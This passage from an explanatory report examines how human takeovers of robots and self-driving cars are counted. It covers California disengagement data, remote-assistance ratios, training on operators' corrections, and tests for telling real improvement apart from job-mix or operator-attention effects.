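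The test on the physical robot also included some help that neither measure records separately. Staff shuffled the objects in the supply bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled bins that were nearly empty if the robot had failed three times in a row. These rules were the same for every model, so they should not greatly distort the comparison between models. They matter more to a factory manager who wants to know how the robot would perform on a night shift with no staff present.

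### California's disengagement figures

The best-known public figures on human takeovers come from California. Companies that tested self-driving vehicles there had to report the miles they drove and every disengagement, a switch from automated driving to a human driver. The last annual set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, gives the mileages below and Nuro's disengagement count, both from the state's data. The counts for Waymo and Zoox are calculated from their mileages and averages.

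| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The companies were not measuring the same thing, so their figures don't show that Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's or more than 90 times as good as Nuro's. Chance is a smaller problem. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its true average could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles, but even the low end is well above Waymo's figure.

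The definition of a disengagement leaves a lot to judgement. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant that the technology had failed, or that safety required the test driver to take immediate control. A driver who takes over because a cyclist looks unsteady may or may not have needed to. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 reports that each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement. One company could therefore count every precautionary takeover, while another excluded most of them after reviewing the recordings.

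The roads differ too. A thousand miles on wide suburban streets at midday may require fewer interventions than ten miles in central San Francisco on a Saturday night, but a per-mile average gives every mile equal weight.

The reports also omit much of the driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that they leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and anything a company does under a deployment permit, which allows it to run a commercial service. Waymo had such a permit. By the California State Assembly's figures, it drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, compared with the 3.3 million test miles used to calculate its average. The three companies' test mileages add up to 4.7 million, close to the total that all companies drove with a safety driver on board, so the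 table probably leaves out driverless testing as well.

Waymo's history shows that average miles per disengagement is a poor measure of progress. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021, *The Robot Report*) gives the company's 2020 figure as 29,945 miles. Its 2025 figure was about a third lower, although by then its cars were making more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The most likely explanation is that routine driving had moved to the commercial service and dropped out of the reports, leaving the test cars to try new software and drive in unfamiliar places.

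Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog treats this as a bad sign for a new project with Uber and Lucid. The cars may have got worse, but they may also have moved to harder streets, or the company may have told its drivers to be more cautious. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed.

The California DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They are more useful for their descriptions of individual disengagements, which include the place and circumstances. Someone evaluating a single company could read these to see what kinds of situations its cars had trouble with.

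### What California requires now

California has since abolished the disengagement reports. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement rules on 28 April. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports begin on 26 August and the first quarterly reports are due by 30 September. Every company must report its collisions and miles, and the other requirements depend on its permit.

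| Permit | Other events to report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Hard braking; system failures in which the driver took over | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Hard braking; immobilisations | Monthly |
| Deployment | Immobilisations; for vehicles that rely on a person ready to take over, system failures | Quarterly |

Under the new definition, a vehicle brakes hard when it slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This leaves almost no room for judgement, so any two companies should get the same count from the same recording. However, the speed limit requirement excludes many city streets, and commercial services do not have to report hard braking at all.

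Immobilisations come closest to showing how much driverless cars depend on people. In an immobilisation, a car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away. The company must report how long the car was stopped, what it tried before a person moved it, and whether the car was in the way of emergency vehicles. These records are much better than the old averages, and they cover commercial services for the first time.

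The rules still omit most remote assistance. If a car stops behind a parked lorry and a remote agent suggests a way round it, the car has continued under its own control and the company has no immobilisation to report. A car could need such advice on every trip and still have no reported immobilisations. The rules therefore don't require companies to disclose how often their remote staff help, which seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey.

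### What Cruise disclosed

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published such figures in November 2023, shortly after California withdrew its driverless permit over a crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company also confirmed to CNBC that a car requested help about every four to five miles, and that there was roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

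Three years earlier, Cruise had reported 28,520 miles per disengagement, according to Crowe. That is about 6,000 times the distance between its requests for help in 2023. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first counts the times a safety driver took over during testing, while the second counts the times a driverless car contacted a remote assistant, often just to confirm that it could proceed. A reader who knew only the first figure could not have known how often people were involved.

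Cruise's numbers imply a plausible length for each assistance session. At an average of 12 miles per hour, a car would take 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles. If assistance took 2 to 4 percent of that time, each session lasted between about 24 seconds and a minute. A session is not the same as an intervention, however. Vogt said the car often opened a session before it was sure it needed help, and solved many of the problems before a person had looked at them.

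### Vehicles per operator

Companies publish the number of vehicles per operator more readily than any other measure of human help, perhaps because it directly affects their costs. The robotaxi company WeRide has reported an increase from 10 to 40 vehicles per remote operator, and its rival Pony.ai has reported 20. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey implies about 43.

The ratio gives an upper limit on how much help the vehicles get. If there is one operator for every 40 vehicles, and each operator helps one vehicle at a time, a vehicle can receive help for at most one fortieth of its time on average.

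| Company | Vehicles per operator | Most time each vehicle can spend getting help |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide, earlier | 10 | 10% |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | 5% to 6.7% |
| Pony.ai | 20 | 5% |
| WeRide, later | 40 | 2.5% |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | 2.3% |

These figures are upper limits on the share of time that vehicles needed help. WeRide's vehicles may have needed help 1 percent of the time throughout, with operators who had little to do at first and were busier later. Parked vehicles also raise the limit. If a third of Waymo's fleet was parked or charging, each agent had about 29 working cars, and the limit would be 3.5 percent.

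Cruise's disclosures show how far a company can stay below the maximum number of cars one assistant could handle. An assistant covering 15 cars that each needed help 2 percent of the time would have been busy for 30 percent of a shift. With 20 cars at 4 percent, the assistant would have been busy for 80 percent of it, which is close to the practical limit. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, callers to a single assistant who is that busy wait, on average, about four times as long as a call lasts.

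A large pool of operators can be as busy as a small one while keeping vehicles waiting much less, because the operators are unlikely to all be occupied at once. A growing company can therefore raise its number of vehicles per operator without improving the vehicles. It can also raise the number by letting vehicles wait longer for help.

The ratio also depends on who counts as an operator. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle. At the time, the company had 15 to 20 vehicles per remote assistant. The operations workers did many other jobs, not all of which affect how well a car drives. But a company that moves a task from its remote assistants to a roadside crew would improve its ratio even though its cars needed as much help as before.

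### What a usable report must state

An evaluator could recalculate all the measures above, and check them against one another, if a company's report stated:

- the rule for counting an intervention, including how close together two commands must be to count as one, and whether help from bystanders, nurses or contractors is included
- requested and unrequested interventions separately, with the number in each grade of severity and the minor ones left in
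- the total time that interventions took, the typical and longest durations, and how long machines waited for an answer
- the jobs attempted and completed, the distance covered, and the hours of active work, with time spent parked or charging shown separately
- the failures in which nobody intervened
- the number of machines working and operators on duty, both on average and at the busiest hour
- the dates, places, software versions and kinds of job, because a change in the mix of work can move the rate by itself.

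## How operators' corrections train the system

Even if a company reported everything on that list, its figures would be hard to interpret, because interventions can change the robot. When an operator steers a hospital robot round a parked bed, the robot completes its delivery and the company records one more intervention. The company may then add the recording to its training data, so that next month its robots get round parked beds without help. This kind of learning works well, and it is one of the better reasons for an intervention rate to fall. But the company is then measuring its robots' performance in the corridors where operators have just taught them, and often on the kinds of mistake those operators corrected.

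### From a takeover to a new policy

The usual loop has five steps:

1. The robot works under its current policy while software records what its sensors detect and what it does, several times a second.
2. An operator sees trouble, or the robot asks for help, and the operator takes over. The recording continues.
3. Software labels each recorded step according to who was in control.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on the old and new recordings together.
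5. The robots receive the new policy and go back to work.

Senft and colleagues' robot tutor and 1X's NEO learn from their operators in broadly similar ways. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, Sirius, for a robot arm that fitted gears onto shafts and packed coffee pods. The researchers first trained the arm on a small number of demonstrations. The arm then worked under an operator's constant watch while the next policy trained in the background.

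The operator's corrections are especially worth copying because they show what to do in a situation the robot could not handle. The robot's actions just before a takeover are probably the mistake that prompted it. Sirius therefore gives each kind of step a weight, which is the share of the training data it should have divided by the share it actually has. In an invented log of 10,000 steps, the weights would be as follows.

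| Kind of step | Steps | Actual share | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Operator's corrections | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's last 15 actions before each takeover | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Liu and colleagues chose 15 actions because these took about two seconds, their operator's typical reaction time. They adapted the half share for corrections from earlier work. Larger and smaller shares produced worse policies in simulation.

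Training on corrections relies on the operator to mark the robot's mistakes. If a tired operator misses one, the software stores it with the robot's other actions, and the next policy learns to copy it. Missed mistakes also keep the intervention count down, so the robot's figures can improve for a while even as its performance gets worse.

With the operator's help, the arm always finished its task. Liu and colleagues also tested each policy without help, and it succeeded more often than policies from the best competing methods, by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on real hardware. Over three rounds, the operator's share of the recorded steps fell on all four tasks. Only one operator worked on each task, and the researchers acknowledge that the operator's skill and tolerance for risk could have affected the results. The operator's share could have fallen simply because the operator came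 to trust the arm, so the unassisted tests are better evidence.

Sirius could also save storage by discarding most of its recordings. The best rule was to discard the runs with the fewest interventions first, and policies trained on the remaining runs did at least as well as those trained on all of them. The training archive of such a system would make the robot seem to need help far more often than it did, so an evaluator should ask for the original log.

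### Why corrections teach more than demonstrations

Operators drive well when they demonstrate deliveries, so the recordings contain few examples of a robot too close to a wall. A policy trained only to copy those recordings will eventually let the robot drift there anyway. The robot then faces a view missing from the training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on how much harm this can do. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses differently from its teacher, averaged over the situations the teacher meets. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most:

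T² × ε

The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T decisions. This is a worst case, but in some tasks the extra error does grow with the square of the task's length.

The limit can be much lower if ε is instead the policy's error rate in the situations it gets into by itself. The extra cost is then at most:

u × T × ε

The term u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the teacher makes every decision after it. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the second limit grows only in proportion to T. But if a wrong decision can tip the robot over on a ramp, even a perfect teacher cannot complete the delivery afterward. Then u can be as large as T, and the second limit is no better than the first.

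Suppose a policy makes the wrong choice once in 1,000 decisions, and each wrong choice carries a penalty of 1. The table shows the largest possible extra penalty for a delivery.

| | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations (T²ε) | 10 | 40 |
| Corrected on its own path, mistakes cost at most 5 (uTε) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Corrected on its own path, mistakes cannot be undone (u = T) | 10 | 40 |

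Using one error rate for every row makes correction look somewhat better than it is. A policy usually matches its teacher less well in the unusual situations its own actions lead to than in those the teacher demonstrates, so ε is likely to be higher in the second formula.

To train a policy that meets the lower limit, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current policy acts, the teacher gives the right action for every situation the policy reaches, and the software adds these examples to the earlier ones and retrains. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the policies comes within a constant of the limit. In this limit, ε is the error rate of the best single policy for all the situations met so far. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round, a teacher whose share of the control shrinks quickly, and a strongly convex training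 objective. A version for limited data needs more rounds. The large neural networks in modern robots don't satisfy the convexity condition, so the result can guide their training but isn't guaranteed to hold.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. When the software only copied a person's driving, extra laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad line. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger policies also got stuck, but their training then included examples of how to get free.

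A fleet operator prevents failures that DAgger's teacher would allow, which matters for evaluation. In the simplest version of DAgger, the teacher never touches the controls after the first round and only supplies the correct steering, even if the kart falls off the track. A hospital operator takes over before the robot hits anything, so the recordings leave out the worst situations the policy would have reached.

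### Requests for help and a second attempt

Sirius needs one operator watching each robot all the time. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one operator can serve several robots. Software compares each robot's run so far with the demonstrations and calls an operator if the run strays too far from all of them. The robot then retraces its movements to an earlier point while a person puts the objects back, and the operator shows it what to do from there.

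The researchers tried this on four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They began each task with 50 demonstrations, then ran three stages of trials and retrained the policy after the first and second. ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. Its success rate rose by 25.9 percent on average, more than four times Sirius's improvement.

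ARMADA probably taught the robots more, since success also rose so much. But the two falls are a poor measure of how much more, because ARMADA's rate started higher, which the researchers attribute to the rewinding. A system whose rate fell from 60 percent to 36.7 percent would have a larger fall than one whose rate fell from 40 percent to 31.2 percent, but would still need more help at the end. The researchers also reset the threshold for calling an operator at the start of each stage, and a more tolerant threshold would lower the rate even if the policy stayed the same.

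Rewinding the robot to a point before its mistake produced better policies than corrections without rewinding, but it also limits what the robot learns. When a robot drops a mug, a person picks up the mug, and the robot goes back to the point before the drop and learns how to avoid it. The robot gets little practice at dealing with a mug on the floor, which it would have to do, or at least report, when working unsupervised.

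Retraining did not fix every failure. The robot still misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deeply its gripper had grasped a cup. Yu and colleagues think more corrections would not fully solve this, because the problem is what the policy perceives, not how it moves. A hospital robot that can't see a glass door may have a similar problem, however many times an operator steers it away.

### Practice as well as correction: π∗0.6

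In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, introduced π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, argue that operators' corrections are good for fixing large mistakes but not for refining a skill. Taking over disrupts the work, and even experts correct unevenly and can't easily teach a robot to be a little faster. The model therefore also learns from its own practice.

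After each run, a person judges whether it succeeded. A second model is trained on these judgements to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action lowers that number enough, the software marks it as positive, and otherwise as negative. Operators' corrections are always marked as positive. The policy is then trained on both kinds of action with their marks, and when the robot is in use, the software prompts the policy for positive actions.

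Three of the experiments give the amount of data in each of two rounds.

| Task | Runs in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Over 90% success; about 50% more items an hour |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice as many boxes an hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

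When making espresso and handling a harder mix of laundry, the robots more than doubled their successes per hour and failed about half as often. The model ran an espresso machine for 13 hours straight.

Operators gave no corrections in two of the three experiments in the table, so an intervention count would have been zero in every round. But people had demonstrated the tasks beforehand, and during training they judged the runs and reset the scene after each one. In the box experiment, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round before doubling, so a company that retrains its robots can't assume that each new policy is better than the last.

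Marking every correction as positive assumes that the operator was right. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people who take over humanoid robots often move hesitantly or make mistakes, because the robots' bodies and hands are hard to control, and that a policy can absorb these habits. *BEE* (2026) describes a more selective method, which learns in which directions of movement operators correct consistently. It keeps the policy close to the corrections in those directions and gives it more freedom in others. With the same amount of new data, the method averaged 91.2 percent success, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two other methods, and had the lowest intervention rate on all three real-world tasks.

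### Successors in 2026

Companies now use operators' corrections to train robots that work for paying customers. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two of its partners, Weave and Ultra. Weave's robots fold clothes for a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in to get the folds right. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's initial training, interventions per load fell by 50 percent. Ultra's robots pack online orders, and the company uses its interventions to improve the next model. One of its robots worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of time, as it is in Weave's figures, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

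In April the company introduced a more general model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that it performs as well as versions tuned for individual tasks. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it matches the specialised π∗0.6 models on laundry, espresso and boxes. Operators can also teach it a new job by talking it through the steps, which a count of takeovers would not include. Developers can then use the recorded instructions to train it to do the job alone.

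Other developers have trained robots in larger groups. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95 percent on eight tasks after training on unassisted runs and human interventions from 16 two-armed robots.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) has the strongest results and describes training with up to 96 robots. Operators first gave demonstrations and corrections. The robots then learned only from their own runs, while people reset the scene and judged whether each run succeeded. When a run failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, looked for similar moments in successful runs by any robot in the fleet, and trained the policy more heavily on what those robots had done.

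In 120 trials on each of five tasks, the final policies succeeded 93.3 to 99.2 percent of the time. In phone packaging, the success rate rose from 79.2 percent when the corrections stopped to 98.3 percent for the final policy, and failures fell from 25 to 2. The trials used two robots that had supplied no training data, a precaution few developers take.

In this project, interventions stopped because the researchers changed the training method. The phone-packaging robots were just starting to practise at that point and still failed one time in five, so a chart of interventions alone would have wrongly suggested that they were becoming independent.

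### What the loop does to an evaluation

In each stage of ARMADA, the researchers used the same 30 trials to score the failure detector and to collect training data. This is legitimate because the policy attempted each trial before learning from it. But within a stage, every trial began with the robot and the objects in the same positions, which makes the stages easier to compare but narrows what they test. Scoring a new policy by replaying old recordings would be much worse, since the policy might already have learned the right answers from them.

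The hospital fleet has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 150 of the 200 interventions in month 1 happened at five awkward spots, such as a slow lift and a heavy fire door. If retraining taught the robots to handle only those five spots, the rate would fall from 20 interventions per 100 deliveries to 5. At a second hospital with five different awkward spots, the rate might start at 20 again. The robots would be more useful to the first hospital, but the company could not promise the second one the same rate.

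Training on data from Weave's robots halved the interventions on Weave's own loads. A laundry with different machines and customers might gain less.

Even the developer can find it hard to tell whether a task overlaps with the training data. Physical Intelligence presented loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a sign that π0.7 can combine old skills in new ways. The model failed without guidance and succeeded when a person coached it step by step. In the training data, the company found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some recordings from a public collection. The Decoder pointed out that the public recordings show a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the task. Physical Intelligence considers those recordings quite different, but concedes that with so much data it can hardly be certain which tasks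 are new. A hospital fleet's training data is easier to check because each recording has a place and a date.

The most serious gap in the training data comes from situations that operators cut short. If robots sometimes drift towards a glass door and operators always take over a metre away, the corrections teach the robots to turn back at one metre, and perhaps to drift less often. But the data contains nothing from the last metre. A robot that gets that close when nobody is watching has no examples to follow, like the Mario policy stuck against an obstacle. Careful operators leave a larger gap than careless ones, and the intervention count doesn't show it.

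*Learning from Fleet Experience* partly avoids this problem, because in the later phase nobody stepped in to correct the robots. They sometimes recovered from their mistakes, and those recoveries became examples to copy. Researchers can accept uncorrected mistakes when the worst outcome is a badly packed phone. A hospital can accept them with a chair in an empty corridor, but not with a patient.

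Retraining also makes it unclear which version of the robot the figures describe. If the company updates its policy every week, the 80 interventions in month 6 come from four or five different policies. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots on the same task could be running different versions at the same time. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that training in batches leaves room for independent tests between updates, and recommends reporting the human intervention rate along with success, speed and safety incidents. To get a figure for one policy, an evaluator has to ask the company to stop updating it for long enough to collect the trials.

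Training and scoring can also overlap less obviously, when both depend on the same kind of judgement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists, for each system, the signal the robot learns from and how its developers check the outcome. The method behind π∗0.6 uses human judgements of success for both. If the raters never notice that a robot scrapes the counter, it can learn that scraping is acceptable and still score well. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that unsafe behaviour can persist in robots that complete their tasks, and do not accept task success as direct evidence of safety. In the hospital, someone who did not help label the training data should grade a sample of the deliveries.

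### Where the learning is real

A company can fairly reply that this is ordinary learning. A new porter also learns a hospital's lifts by working there, and nobody discounts the skill for that reason. The theory supports the company too, because DAgger works by training the policy on the situations it will meet. If the robots will stay in the same building, make the same deliveries and have the same operators on call, their recent record there is a better guide than a test anywhere else.

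There is also good evidence that robots can learn more than how to handle particular difficult situations. After training, π∗0.6 folded laundry for over two hours without interruption in a home that was new to it. Physical Intelligence says the laundry included 50 different items the model had not seen before. The Decoder reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data, and succeeded 80 percent of the time, about as well as experienced teleoperators on their first attempts with the same machine.

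Yu and colleagues tested this more directly. They had three robots fold towels in three different settings while operators corrected them, then tried the retrained policy in a fourth. Success in the fourth setting rose with each round, and rose further than when a single robot had practised in a single setting. The study covered only one task and one new setting, but this is the right kind of test for whether training carries over to new places, as a test at a held-out site would be for the hospital fleet. A fall in interventions during training could not have shown that.

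The reply is weakest when the company wants to remove the operators, because a system whose operators always stepped in before a failure might not have learned how to recover from one. The porter has bumped a trolley into a door frame and seen what happened. A porter whose supervisor had always grabbed the trolley in time might know every lift in the building and still not know what to do when a trolley starts to tip.

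## Finding out what caused a decline

Robots learn from operators' corrections, so a better policy probably accounts for part of the hospital fleet's tenfold fall in interventions. Other changes over the same months could also have lowered the rate. An evaluator can't tell from the monthly totals which changes did, but can test for each one.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
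|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | Run a frozen old version beside the new one | The old version needs more interventions |
| The work got easier | Split the results by type of job | The rate within each type has hardly fallen |
| The robots know the site | Run both versions at a held-out site | The new version loses its lead |
| Operators tolerate more or pay less attention | Exchange operators; rescore recordings blind | Fresh operators step in more; raters find more missed problems |
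| Each operator watches more robots | Plant harmless faults while varying the number of robots | Busier operators miss more of them |
| The counting rule changed | Recount both months' raw logs under one rule | The two rates move closer together |
| The robots ask for help less often | Plant faults that should prompt a request | Fewer of them lead to one |

Several causes can act at once, and their effects multiply. If easier work halves the intervention rate and inattentive operators halve it again, the rate falls to a quarter of its original level even though the robots have not changed.

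The easiest tests use records the company already has. Suppose it counted every command separately in month 1, but by month 6 was counting commands given within ten seconds of each other as one. Recounting the raw logs under one rule would show how much of the decline came from the change in counting, but a company that kept only its monthly totals can't do this.

### How much the mix of jobs explains

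Suppose the counting rule stayed the same, and the log sorts deliveries into easy and hard ones.

| | Month 1 deliveries | Month 1 interventions | Interventions per delivery | Month 6 deliveries | Month 6 interventions expected at month 1 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 3,800 | 152 |
| Hard | 500 | 180 | 0.36 | 200 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 4,000 | 224 |

With unchanged skill and supervision, the fleet would have needed 224 interventions in month 6, or 0.056 per delivery. The rate would have fallen 3.6-fold just because most of the work was now easy. The fleet actually needed 80 interventions, so the other causes account for the remaining 2.8-fold drop.

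The factor of 2.8 is less certain than it looks, because month 1 had only 20 interventions on easy deliveries and the calculation scales them up to 152. Even if interventions happen independently, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere between 1.9 and 4.1.

The answer also depends on which month's mix of easy and hard deliveries the company uses. Suppose 50 of the interventions in month 6 came on easy deliveries and 30 on hard ones. At month 6's rates, month 1's deliveries would have needed about 82 interventions instead of 200. In this calculation, the change in mix explains a factor of 4.1 and leaves a factor of 2.5. Both calculations are legitimate, but a company that can choose after seeing the results will probably prefer the one that gives its software more credit.

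An overall factor doesn't show which deliveries improved. If the hard ones still needed 72 interventions in month 6, the easy ones needed only 8, and all the progress was on work the robots already did fairly well. A hospital that wanted help with its hard deliveries would not have benefited.

The company should define "hard" by facts known before the robot sets off, such as whether the route includes a lift. If staff label a delivery hard because the robot got into trouble, the easy ones will look almost free of interventions no matter how well the robots perform. Two categories may also be too coarse, since the easy deliveries of month 6 could be shorter than those of month 1.

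### Running the old version again

To separate the software's effect from that of other changes, the company can test the month 1 version against the current one. It freezes both versions, randomly assigns each delivery to one of them during the same weeks, and does not tell the operators which version is running. Both versions are then tested in the same building, with the same operators, mix of jobs and counting rule.

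Suppose the old version now needs 28 interventions per 1,000 deliveries and the new one needs 20. The change in job mix alone would have lowered the old version's rate to 56. Better software therefore explains a factor of 1.4, and something else, perhaps the operators or changes to the building, has halved the rate since month 1. Multiplied by the factor of 3.6 for the job mix, these account for the tenfold fall.

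A difference between 28 and 20 interventions could easily be chance. With 4,000 deliveries for each version, the same rates would give 112 interventions against 80, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference (p is about 0.02). But that would take the fleet two months, and the hospital might reasonably object to using an inferior robot that long. To reduce the harm, the old version could carry only supplies that nobody is waiting for, as long as the new version carried the same kinds so that the comparison stayed fair.

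The new version could also score better merely because it requests help less often, so the evaluator should compare successful deliveries as well as interventions. Operators may recognise the old version by how it drives.

This test is possible only if the company has kept its old software. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend treating every retraining or policy change as a repair, recording the version and comparing failures before and after. Such a record would also show whether an update had made the robots worse.

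Even if the new version clearly does better, the improvement may come from familiarity with one building, because the robots trained on its corridors. The company can repeat the comparison at a held-out site, a hospital that supplied no training data. It should run both versions there, since the new hospital may be easier or harder than the original one. If the old version needs 1.4 times as many interventions as the new one at the original hospital, but no more at the held-out one, most of the improvement came from learning the original building. Once the company trains on corrections made at the held-out hospital, that site is no longer held out.

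Removing a small doubt about whether a good record carries over can take a lot of evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. Together with strong evidence from before the road tests, that record gives 95 percent confidence that the car's fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, about the average for American drivers.

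If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous in a second city, the car needs no further testing there. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, far more than the first city required. The method is designed to assume the worst case that the evidence allows. The same figures apply to a new software version.

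### Operators who let more go

In the worked example, something other than the software or the job mix halved the intervention rate. The cause was probably a change in the operators' behavior, because people intervene less as they come to trust a machine. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) models a supervisor who watches the robot less and stops it less often as trust rises.

Chen et al. (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed how much interventions can fall when the robot's skill does not change. A robot cleared three bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and at each step a person could let it continue or intervene. It never failed. For half the participants, it went for the glass first. For the others, it used a model of their trust to plan its order, starting with the bottles and leaving the glass until last. The second order cut the intervention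 rate on the glass by 31 percent among 201 people who watched videos online, and by 71 percent among 20 people who worked with the real robot.

The second experiment was small, but both results are in the same direction, and they complicate the job-mix calculation. As the hospital fleet moved towards easy deliveries, its operators would have watched thousands of uneventful trips. They may then have trusted the robots more on hard deliveries too. The rate on hard deliveries could therefore fall even if the robots had not improved, and splitting the results by type of job would not reveal this.

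A questionnaire might not reveal it either. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between Chen et al.'s two groups, although their interventions did.

The robot's requests for help can also affect its supervisor's trust. In a model fitted in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), successes raise trust, failures lower it, and asking for assistance can help repair it. A robot that asks sensibly in month 1 may therefore get fewer unrequested interventions in month 6.

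Operators sometimes have good reason to trust a robot more. An operator who has learned that a robot can free itself from behind a trolley is right to let it do so. The count then falls because the operator has stopped giving unnecessary help. This is good for the hospital, but it doesn't mean the robot has learned anything.

Inattention is more worrying. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed ten people for a month as they got used to a Volvo that could steer within its lane and control its speed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that by the end they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn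 to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later trial in which the first two of three groups of drivers were also more distracted in the second half of the month.

These were small groups of private drivers, not paid operators watching a screen. But the hospital's operator may also miss things because the number of robots on shift grew from 5 to 20.

Zhao and colleagues argue that as a car's software improves, its safety driver probably becomes less able to step in when needed, because the driver loses track of the situation and is slower to believe that anything is wrong. If so, interventions would fall faster than the car's mistakes.

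### Testing the operators

To find out whether its operators have changed, the company can spend a few weeks randomly assigning shifts either to the usual staff or to operators with the same training who have never worked with this fleet. If the newcomers step in twice as often with the same robots, the low intervention rate in month 6 is partly due to the usual operators. The test can't show which group is better at judging when to step in, since newcomers may intervene unnecessarily because they are nervous.

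Blind rescoring can help identify the cause of the decline. The evaluator mixes recordings from months 1 and 6, removes the dates and ends each clip before any takeover, so that raters cannot see what the operator did. The raters mark when they think the robot needed help. The sample must include deliveries without interventions, because any problems the operators missed would be in those recordings.

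Suppose the operators acted on 90 percent of those moments in month 1 and 45 percent in month 6. That drop would account for the missing factor of 2. If they acted on 90 percent in both months, the evaluator should look for another cause, such as a change to the building.

Raters make mistakes too. When IIHS first published its Volvo results, it reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to show inattention and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. It then found errors in the video coding, had all the Volvo footage recoded, and got the higher figures. The conclusion stayed the same, but the size of the effect changed considerably. At least two people should therefore score each clip independently, and the evaluator should report how often they agree.

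Planted faults avoid some of this disagreement, because the evaluator knows when each one happens. The evaluator could, for example, make a robot drift slowly towards a foam block in an empty corridor, with someone beside it holding a stop button. If an operator catches 36 of 40 such faults while watching five robots but 24 of 40 while watching 20, the heavier workload is making the operator miss more of them. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when. The faults also need to be rare, since someone who expects one every hour will watch unusually carefully.

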